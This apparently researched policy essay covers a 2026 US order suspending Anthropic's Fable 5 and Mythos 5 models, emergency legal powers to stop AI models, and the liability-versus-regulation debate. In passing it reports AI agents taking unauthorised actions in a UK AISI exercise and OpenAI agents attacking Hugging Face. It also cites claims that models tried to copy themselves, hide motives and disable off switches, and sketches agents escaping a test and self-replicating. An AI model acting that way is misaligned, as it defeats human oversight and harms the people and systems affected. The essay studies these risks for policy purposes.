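Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June, arguing among other things that it had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided the legal questions, so they will still be open if the department sends another such letter.

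### Customers, allies and open models

Legion is an American company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. The company told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had a real problem, because it could not know whether the shutdown would last a week or a year, but its claim seems exaggerated for a model that had been on sale for three days, especially as Anthropic's older models still worked.

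Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that if the ban continued, customers might need controls on internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a restricted model, in case a foreign employee was using them.

The order cut off UK AISI's access while it was testing the models. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch and was one of the few outside bodies able to check whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. Semafor reported that European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Mythos 5's foreign partners waited longest, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore their access when Fable 5 returned.

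In October, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have to list such risks in a prospectus, so the warning does not show how much the shutdown cost.

The order also gave foreign buyers a reason to prefer open-weight models, which the Commerce Department cannot switch off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the message to those buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." By then, Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that competed with Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

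Predictions of such a shift are easier to find than usage figures that show one. Even if use of open models rose that summer, it would be hard to attribute the rise to the order, because Moonshot AI released the much stronger Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 came back.

### The case for stopping first

A government can restore access to a model later, but it cannot undo what attackers have already done with it. Hoefer finds this argument harder to dismiss than critics admit, because officials who wait for proof that a danger is new may act too late. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the same case from an export lawyer's point of view, which is that officials should stop the transfer first and judge the technical merits afterwards.

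The circumstances made caution more reasonable. Anthropic itself had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A narrow bypass found within days could have been the first of many. Stopping the model early also disrupted users less than it would have after they had built a year's work around it.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as writing, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." He had a point about the company's publicity, but a developer that expects such an order has less reason to be candid about its next model's dangers.

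### The case against the order

Export controls are meant to keep a capability from an adversary. If Kimi K2.7 could do everything that Amazon's report showed, then Chinese military intelligence lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. American and allied defenders could no longer use the model. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. AI Village helped draft the letter, and its *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states may regulate AI companies but asks for a more grounded and transparent process.

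The order also implied a standard no developer could meet. Reddie argues that nobody can make a useful frontier model impossible to jailbreak, and by late 2025 UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Amazon's technique was much narrower. If one narrow bypass is enough to remove a model, officials could remove any model they chose. EFF complains that they left comparable models on sale. Because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, some observers suspected that the order was another punishment, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating it.

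The argument for caution justifies a short pause better than a long one. On 12 June officials did not know how serious the finding was, and they could reasonably have asked for a few days to check. The most useful check was to try the same tasks on other models, which testers could probably have done within days. A result like Anthropic's would have removed most of the reason for keeping Fable 5 offline. Mythos 5 is a harder case because its abilities exceeded those of other models. The suspected link to China concerned who was using it, and the government could have dealt with that by restricting the partners it distrusted, as it had already done with the telecommunications company.

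### A fast stop with no marked exit

The government acted faster than any lawsuit or ordinary rulemaking could have. About a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, and less than five hours between the letter and the shutdown.

The order was much less precise. It divided users by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone. Even if Anthropic had been able to check, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British government tester could not. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send every request related to cybersecurity to an older model until testers had finished, and most users would have noticed little difference. Anthropic's filters already pass the requests they block to Claude Opus 4.8.

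Anthropic also had too little chance to respond. It already knew about the bypass from Amazon, but when the order arrived, the government had given it only verbal evidence, and 90 minutes is not enough to test a disputed claim and repair a safeguard. Officials say Anthropic had failed to take the problem seriously. They could have strengthened that complaint by giving the company a written account of the fault and a deadline of a day or two.

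Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but did not say what the company had to fix. The House members asked what the criteria were for lifting the restrictions and who would decide. Anthropic got its models back online through daily talks, which took 18 days. A company valued at $965 billion can send a team of experts to Washington at short notice, but a small developer might not get a meeting.

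Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control based on technical thresholds, which would apply to every developer, so each would know in advance what might bring a restriction. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". According to S&P Global, he also warned that BIS could restrict the models of companies that stay outside the review in Trump's June executive order. That order describes the review as voluntary.

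## Legal powers for an AI emergency

The Commerce Department relied on export law in June because the United States has no law designed to stop a dangerous model. An emergency power lets officials act without the procedures that normally protect the people affected. Five features determine what such a power can do: the trigger (the event that lets officials use it), the standard of evidence (how sure they must be that the event has happened), the permitted acts (what they may then do or order), the duration of an order, and review (who can overturn it).

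Most of the powers in the table are older than frontier AI. There is no public record of any government using one of them to stop a frontier model.

| Power | Trigger | Evidence | Permitted acts | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I (US) | A national defence need | The president's judgement | Direct what companies supply and to whom | No fixed limit while the Act is in force | Courts |
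| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | A foreign threat and a declared emergency | The president's judgement | Block property and dealings in which foreigners have an interest | One year, renewable | Courts; Congress can end the emergency |
| Communications Act, section 706, on wire networks (US) | War or a threat of war | The president's proclamation | Close or take over communications facilities | Up to six months after the threat ends | Courts; Congress can end it sooner |
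| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | A breach of duties or a systemic risk | Action must be "necessary and appropriate" | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Britain) | A threat of serious damage to people, the environment or security | Ministers must be "satisfied" that it exists or is close | Nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do | 30 days, or seven without Parliament's approval | Parliament and courts |
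| Cybersecurity Law (China) | A major security incident | The State Council's decision | Restrict network communications in an area | "Temporary" | No independent court |

### American powers

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts and put government orders ahead of their other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software. They have used the allocation power far less since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper, although Trump and Biden both redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

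In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to compel Anthropic to supply the military. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he might force the company to tailor its model to the military's needs, which could have meant supplying the existing Claude without the contract's limits on its use, or retraining Claude to remove its safeguards. The difference matters because the Act does not clearly let the government demand a product that a company doesn't already make, and a regulation normally lets companies refuse such orders.

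Anthropic would have had a good case against a demand to retrain Claude, because a retrained Claude looks like a new product. It is harder to say whether Claude without the contract limits would also be a new product. The government could argue that the weights were the same and only the terms had changed, while Anthropic could argue that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. No court had to decide, because by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen a supply chain risk designation instead, according to Lawfare.

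In an AI emergency, the government would more likely want a company to stop supplying something than to start. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing an item or prohibit the use of particular services. As written, these regulations would let the department tell a cloud company not to run a certain model. But Congress created the allocation power to share out scarce resources, and a judge could reasonably hold that banning a product does not allocate it.

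The Act's powers can also expire when they are needed. Most were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. On 8 October, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million under the Act (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), which suggests that Congress extended it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Congress also let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, so officials cannot use the Act to seize a data centre outright.

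The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the usual basis for American sanctions, covers an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which lets the Treasury freeze the assets of hackers who steal trade secrets. But in 2020 federal judges stopped President Trump from using the Act to ban TikTok, partly because the Act protects the exchange of "informational materials". A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection.

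Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president, after proclaiming a state or threat of war, to "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication". A separate provision on radio requires only a national emergency. President Roosevelt used section 706 to control communications during the Second World War, but no president has used it to shut down the internet. It is unclear whether a data centre would count as a wire communication facility, since it mainly processes data rather than carrying messages.

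### Europe, Britain and China

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act is the existing power that most directly covers frontier models. It lets the European Commission request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a request, and a developer that refuses a request risks a fine. The Commission has not announced any use of this power. Oddly, the Act sets a higher standard for requiring safeguards against systemic risk than for withdrawing a model. Requiring safeguards takes an evaluation and a "serious and substantiated concern".

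Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is broad enough to cover most AI disasters, but no government has ever used it to make emergency regulations, even during the pandemic. Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs from several parties have proposed a more specific power. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow ministers to be given "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. A minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and an operator could ask the High Court to cancel certain enforcement measures or award compensation.

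MPs debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June, but backbench amendments seldom succeed without government support. The bill had reached the House of Lords by late August. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the bill also covers government directions when national security is at risk. Those directions might apply to a data centre even without Sobel's amendment.

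The amendment's rules on preparation may be its most useful part, because the 2004 Act gives ministers plenty of authority but doesn't ensure that data centre operators know how to carry out their orders. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. After an incident, they would also have to investigate it and reduce the risk of a repeat before reopening.

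British ministers could not use either power to switch off a computer in Virginia. In the June debate, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Labour MP Chi Onwurah raised the opposite problem, that a foreign decision could disrupt British public services, and cited the American order on Fable 5 as an example.

China's regulator can use its ordinary powers to suspend a chatbot that breaks the rules. In a wider emergency, the authorities can restrict communications across a region. They cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in 2009, before the Cybersecurity Law existed. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring", early warning and emergency response for AI. China's general approach to emergencies has four phases: prevention,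 warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) argues that China could carry out the first two for AI by testing for dangerous abilities and planning safeguards in advance for each level of risk.

### If someone steals the weights

The next three cases are invented but resemble the scenarios in Wasil, Smith and colleagues' *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how ready the US government is for AI threats.

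Suppose a foreign hacker copies the weights of a leading model to a server abroad. If the file is one terabyte, the hacker can make another copy in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The developer can fix the security flaw but cannot delete the copies.

The economic powers Act fits this case best. Once officials know who the thief is, the Treasury can within a day impose sanctions that bar American cloud companies and banks from serving that person. Identifying the thief may take weeks or months, and the thief could evade the sanctions for a while by using a false name. If the thief is in the United States, police need an ordinary search warrant more than an emergency power. Article 93 would be almost useless, because the Commission would withdraw the developer's lawful copy, not the stolen one.

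The government could use priority orders, its best-established power under the Defense Production Act, to put defenders such as hospitals and power companies first in line for the developer's strongest model or a security firm's services. These orders could reduce the damage, but they would not get the weights back.

### If a public model helps with a biological weapon

Suppose government testers find that a popular chatbot can guide someone without scientific training through making a dangerous pathogen. They should first phone the developer, which can block the topic or switch the model off within hours. OpenAI fixed the serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day without being ordered to.

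If the developer refuses, American officials have only awkward choices. The economic powers Act requires a foreign threat, and this one may not be foreign. A stop order under the Defense Production Act would be legally untested. A company that received one could comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which Rozenshtein says can take only days. The Commission's power fits much better, but it covers only the European market, and using it might take weeks if officials evaluated the model and held a dialogue first. Sobel's amendment wouldn't apply, because nobody has compromised a network.

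An order cannot take back answers that users already have. Officials would therefore also need the developer's records to identify the users who had asked for them, and a hasty shutdown that destroyed those records would make this harder. If the developer had published the weights, websites could take them down, but downloaded copies would keep working.

### If agents spread across rented computers

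In the last case, AI agents escape from a test, steal payment details and rent computers from several cloud companies, where they start more copies of themselves. The fastest remedy is for the cloud companies to close the fraudulent accounts. They can do this under their own terms, without emergency law, but recognising the accounts is difficult.

An order that stops most copies of an AI agent may help only briefly. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and the number doubles every day. If the order stops 95 per cent of them, the remaining 50 would grow back to 1,000 in a little over four days. To prevent this, investigators would have to find nearly all the copies at nearly the same time, in every country where the agents had rented a machine.

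American investigators have some relevant experience. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted Chinese spying software from about 4,200 American computers under court warrants. But that operation took months, and the software did not respond by searching for other computers to infect.

Section 706 could in theory let the president shut down whole networks after proclaiming a threat of war. A shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people hunting for the agents. Sobel's amendment has a gap in its definitions, though it otherwise seems a natural fit. It covers AI systems that a data centre makes available to many people in Britain or to essential services. Escaped experimental agents might not be available to anyone, so a court could find that the power did not apply to the kind of incident the amendment's sponsors seem to fear most.

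### Proposed powers to block a model

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October would make that authority hard to use. The risk would have to meet the bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court first. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim.

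There are good reasons to involve a judge. In June the Commerce Department took two models offline without publishing its evidence, and a court might have asked for that evidence the same weekend. A court could also act quickly, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours when lives are at risk.

The requirement that the risk be imminent is a bigger obstacle. In the biological weapon case, the testers know what the model can do but not whether anyone is planning an attack. A judge could accept all their evidence and still find that the risk is not imminent. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a failed federal case could leave nobody else to act.

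Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft bill puts the company's June proposals into legal language for congressional offices and omits some of what the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, responds that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording that overrides state laws, but this change alone would not alter the test for blocking a model.

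The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order without going to court first. That suits the biological weapon case, provided an evaluator notices the danger. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report it, which would be too long for agents that double in number every day. The bill's critics also want it to cover containment more fully. After the attack on Hugging Face, Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for new wording on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Hashim, who is otherwise highly critical of Anthropic's draft, thinks it handles containment failures and company security better than the FRONTIER Act does.

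Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more forceful bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security secretary could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports a maximum penalty of $20 million per violation.

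The option to slow a model down is valuable because officials could limit a suspicious service without cutting off every customer. A full shutdown could still disrupt businesses that depend on the model, a problem that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. Semafor points to a technical objection, that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. A developer can make the switch harder to disable by putting it outside the model's reach, for example in the power supply or the network connection. But the developer can't shut down copies running on someone else's computers, so the bill would do more to prevent a model from escaping than to stop one that already has.

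A better law might borrow from each proposal. Officials with written evidence of a serious danger could order a model stopped or slowed at once, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a court extended it. Federal judges use the same limit for temporary restraining orders issued without hearing the other side. The court would have to weigh the harm of acting against the harm of waiting, and the government would have to tell the developer what to fix. The law would still depend on officials learning of the danger in time.

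### Detection, staff and phone numbers

Researchers have written far more about preventing a loss of control than about responding to one. Ross Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 tries to fill this gap by dividing the work into response (containing and neutralising the system) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the harm). The two support each other. For example, if a hospital can work offline for a week, investigators have another week to find the AI agents.

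RAND has studied both how to prepare for a loss of control over AI and what to try as a last resort. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends, among other measures, that governments help protect model weights and that developers build security into their systems from the start. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what might work against a system that had already spread worldwide. The options included shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, and releasing other software to hunt the rogue system. Vermeer found that existing tools might well fail and that some could do enormous damage themselves, which is a strong argument for funding early detection.

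The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes seven warning signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They include deception and scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Officials would rarely see either from outside a company, because the evidence is in test records and internal logs. Even the people running a test can miss the signs. UK AISI had designed the exercise in which its agents took unauthorised actions, but it took three days to notice them.

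Exercises can show where a response would fail. In June 2024 CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played government agencies that received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference.

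These exercises are good practice for deciding under uncertainty, but they don't show whether a shutdown order would work. To test that, a developer would have to shut down a real system, or at least a realistic copy, while observers timed the shutdown and checked for processes still running. Sobel's amendment would come closest to requiring such tests, because it would make operators rehearse receiving and carrying out a shutdown order.

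Skilled staff are also scarce, since CAISSI has a small budget and CISA has lost people. An emergency team would need specialists in AI, networks, biology and law who could start work within an hour, including at weekends. No agency could justify employing all of them full-time for a rare event, but one could train and pay a reserve drawn from universities, government laboratories and companies. Rules would have to keep reservists out of cases involving their own employers.

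Setting up contact points would be much cheaper. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House almost by chance, and according to California, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its own agents had attacked the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an operations centre that answers calls from power plants day and night. An AI agency could set up a similar centre and test it by phoning each developer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can turn a model off.

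## The case for and against acting in real time

A government can make companies pay for harm after it happens (liability), or it can set safety rules and enforce them beforehand (safety regulation). In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper that a law journal published in 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out a standard way to choose between them. He compared them on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits everyday accidents, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need safety regulation.

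### Shavell's four points

Liability has an advantage in knowledge because developers know how they trained a model and can watch how customers use it. But officials know more about some of the dangers, such as foreign spies and biological weapons. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, since finding one creates evidence for a future plaintiff. This matters because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks, as Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls tort liability, the duty to compensate people for injuries, "actively perverse" in some respects.

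Whether a developer could pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets worth hundreds of billions, so they could pay that much themselves. Trout was less sure about start-ups, whose value lies mostly in algorithms and in staff who can leave. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but by May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Anthropic could now probably raise $20 billion, but its shares would be worth far less if it had just caused a catastrophe.

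Victims may also be unable to sue. If a criminal breaks into a company's network, the company may never learn that the criminal used a model, let alone which one. If the criminal ran the model on their own computers, the developer has no record of it either. Even if the victim has proof, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Some cases are easier, and investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI.

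Liability costs little until somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to examine safe models too. But there are few frontier developers, and an evaluation costs at most a few million dollars. Lawsuits are expensive by comparison, with several American estimates putting legal and administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. The main drawback of reviewing models is that it delays their release.

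Liability works fairly well for everyday harms, such as a faulty answer that costs a customer money. It works worst for catastrophes, because a developer may be unable to pay for the damage and victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source.

### A precaution the company skips

Shavell put the problem into a formula in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a chance *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. But the company cannot pay more than its assets, *y*, and pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p(x)q* × min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If the harm exceeds the company's assets, or if victims might not sue, the company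 spends too little on precautions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in harm, the company can pay at most $50 billion, and victims are certain to sue and win. The expected harm to society is $5 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $0.5 billion. A $1 billion precaution that removed the danger would leave society $4 billion better off, but the company would skip it because it would save only $0.5 billion in expected liability.

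If victims had only an even chance of winning, the company's expected liability would fall to $0.25 billion. Liability alone would justify the precaution only if the company could pay more than $100 billion, or more than $200 billion if victims had an even chance of winning.

Real executives also care about their consciences and reputations, so some would take the precaution anyway. Others would be less careful than the formula predicts. Trout thinks young AI companies tend to be overconfident and are racing one another for customers. A founder who put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, for example, would count only $50 million in expected liability.

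Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should come first because it makes developers bear the cost of the risks they create. He accepts that compensation would not be feasible after a catastrophe, so in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* he proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to account for disasters that could have happened.

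Punitive damages would have to be very large. Suppose the same precaution also removes a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million accident. To make the precaution worthwhile for the company, a court would have to add about $5 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, or 50 times the harm. The US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil's idea would work better for companies that could pay for most of the damage in a disaster, because smaller punitive damages would be enough to make precautions worthwhile for them.

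### What a gate costs

The alternative is a compulsory test before release. If the test delayed each release by 30 days, and each day of delay cost society $50 million in lost benefits, the total would be $1.5 billion per release. For comparison, Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in August, or about $178 million a day.

If the test catches half of dangerous releases, and each would have caused $500 billion in harm, the gate saves an average of $250 billion multiplied by the chance that a release is dangerous. The gate costs $1.5 billion, so it breaks even when that chance is 0.6 per cent (1.5 ÷ 250). At 1 per cent, it saves $2.5 billion on average, before subtracting its cost.

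Tests also fail safe models. Suppose each false alarm adds another 60 days, at a cost of $3 billion.

| Safe models that fail the test | Chance of disaster needed for the gate to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60% |
| 10% | 0.72% |
| 20% | 0.84% |
| 34% | 1.00% |

If one release in 100 is dangerous and 10 per cent of safe models fail, then out of 1,000 releases the gate would stop five of the ten dangerous models and 99 of the 990 safe ones. The gate would still be worth having, even though developers would see about 20 false alarms for every correct one and might well conclude that the testers were incompetent.

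The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the harm were $50 billion instead of $500 billion, the gate would break even only if the chance of disaster were at least 6 per cent, before counting false alarms. But the developer could pay for all of that harm, so liability would give it enough reason to take precautions if victims could sue. A gate is therefore best kept for harms too large for a developer to pay for. It should also be short, because a 13-day delay, as for GPT-5.6, lowers the break-even chance for a $500 billion disaster to 0.26 per cent.

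Ordering the company to take the $1 billion precaution would leave society $4 billion better off, compared with $1 billion for testing. But officials would have to know which precaution works, and they rarely do.

Much of the debate depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. "I think this is becoming a panic," David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Someone who thinks the risk is far below 0.6 per cent can accept all this arithmetic and still reject the gate.

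### The case for acting early

The case for acting early rests on four claims: some harms cannot be undone, governments can learn of the danger in time, they can respond effectively, and their mistakes do less harm than the disasters they prevent.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, uses the example of a medicine to illustrate irreversible harm. In 1937 an American company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Inspectors retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, but it would be impossible to retrieve model weights once they were published.

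Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies before a new model helps to find a treatment. This is the best objection to the claim, and it applies to every product that regulators hold back. But a month's delay usually does limited harm, while an engineered pandemic might kill millions. That justifies delaying models that could help cause such a disaster, but not delaying every new chatbot.

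Governments may not learn of a danger in time. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that researchers have neglected what should happen once they occur. Officials can still test for a few known dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and British testers have repeatedly found ways around safeguards before a launch. Monitoring and the courts would have to deal with harms that nobody thought to test for.

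Officials' ability to act effectively depends largely on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a scheme in which CAISI must test each model, but the developer may release it if the agency misses a deadline. An understaffed agency would let many models through untested. However, the institute counts only about five frontier laboratories, so a government could afford enough testers if it wanted them.

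Requiring approval only at release would miss models that developers use only internally. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers also get permission before starting a large training run. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on the release tests, and the regulator would approve the model only if it passed them. This process would give officials more opportunities to cause delay.

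The claim about the cost of mistakes is the most doubtful. A government can lift a mistaken pause, but officials may be as slow to do so as drug regulators were to approve medicines. Short time limits can help with that, but not if the risk is too low to justify routine review. If only one release in 1,000 were dangerous, each review in the example would cost $1.5 billion and save $0.25 billion on average, even if the test never failed a safe model. The reviews together would do more harm than good, even though any single mistake would cost little compared with a disaster.

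### How Trump's allies split

President Trump's supporters in the technology industry disagreed about early action after the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Sacks wrote that Trump had been right to favour innovation in the race with other countries, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic's models, took the opposing view.

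Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also quotes people from the wider industry. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that AI had advanced quickly because laboratories kept overtaking one another. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish", since investors may pay less for a company whose best products the government can delay. But Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation and objected to "a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought the government's involvement was important if it could balance safety with access. Some of the critics therefore objected to unpredictable rules, and a published law would satisfy them.

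Sacks would object even to a published law. In August he said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, and that its long queues would hold the United States back against China. The next month he told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves if they were worried (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He rejected an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate a slowdown, and an approval process that would replace product liability.

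Constantin compares Sacks's view with the EU's. From 9 December 2026, the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that its maker was careless. The EU is adding this liability to the AI Act's safety duties and inspection powers, whereas Sacks wants liability to make an approval process unnecessary.

Sacks's position is reasonable for harms that a developer can pay for. It is weaker for larger harms, because a company like the $50 billion one in the example skips the precaution even when victims are certain to sue. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to a less careful rival, which is why developers want to coordinate.

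### Testing the arguments against review

Critics argue that officials know too little to judge a frontier model. Shavell's model partly supports this view, because a regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. But government testers have found faults that developers missed, as CAISI did in ChatGPT Agent. Officials seem better at finding faults than at designing models, so they could require a developer to fix a fault and let its engineers decide how.

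Power over releases can also lead to favouritism and abuse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects any review agency to punish companies that politicians dislike. He considers the informal American system worse than a formal one that gives public reasons and allows appeals. His claim that companies refusing tests will likely face retaliation goes beyond the evidence, because no American developer is known to have refused a test.

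His argument for a formal law is much stronger, although such a law would not prevent every abuse. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it used statutes that require written findings, and a judge still found that it had retaliated unlawfully.

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competition. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him calling this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Techdirt quotes a news report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta similarly feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

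A review costing a few million dollars would hardly deter a company that spends billions on training. Secret rules are a bigger problem for small developers. Stan notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it showed companies its framework.

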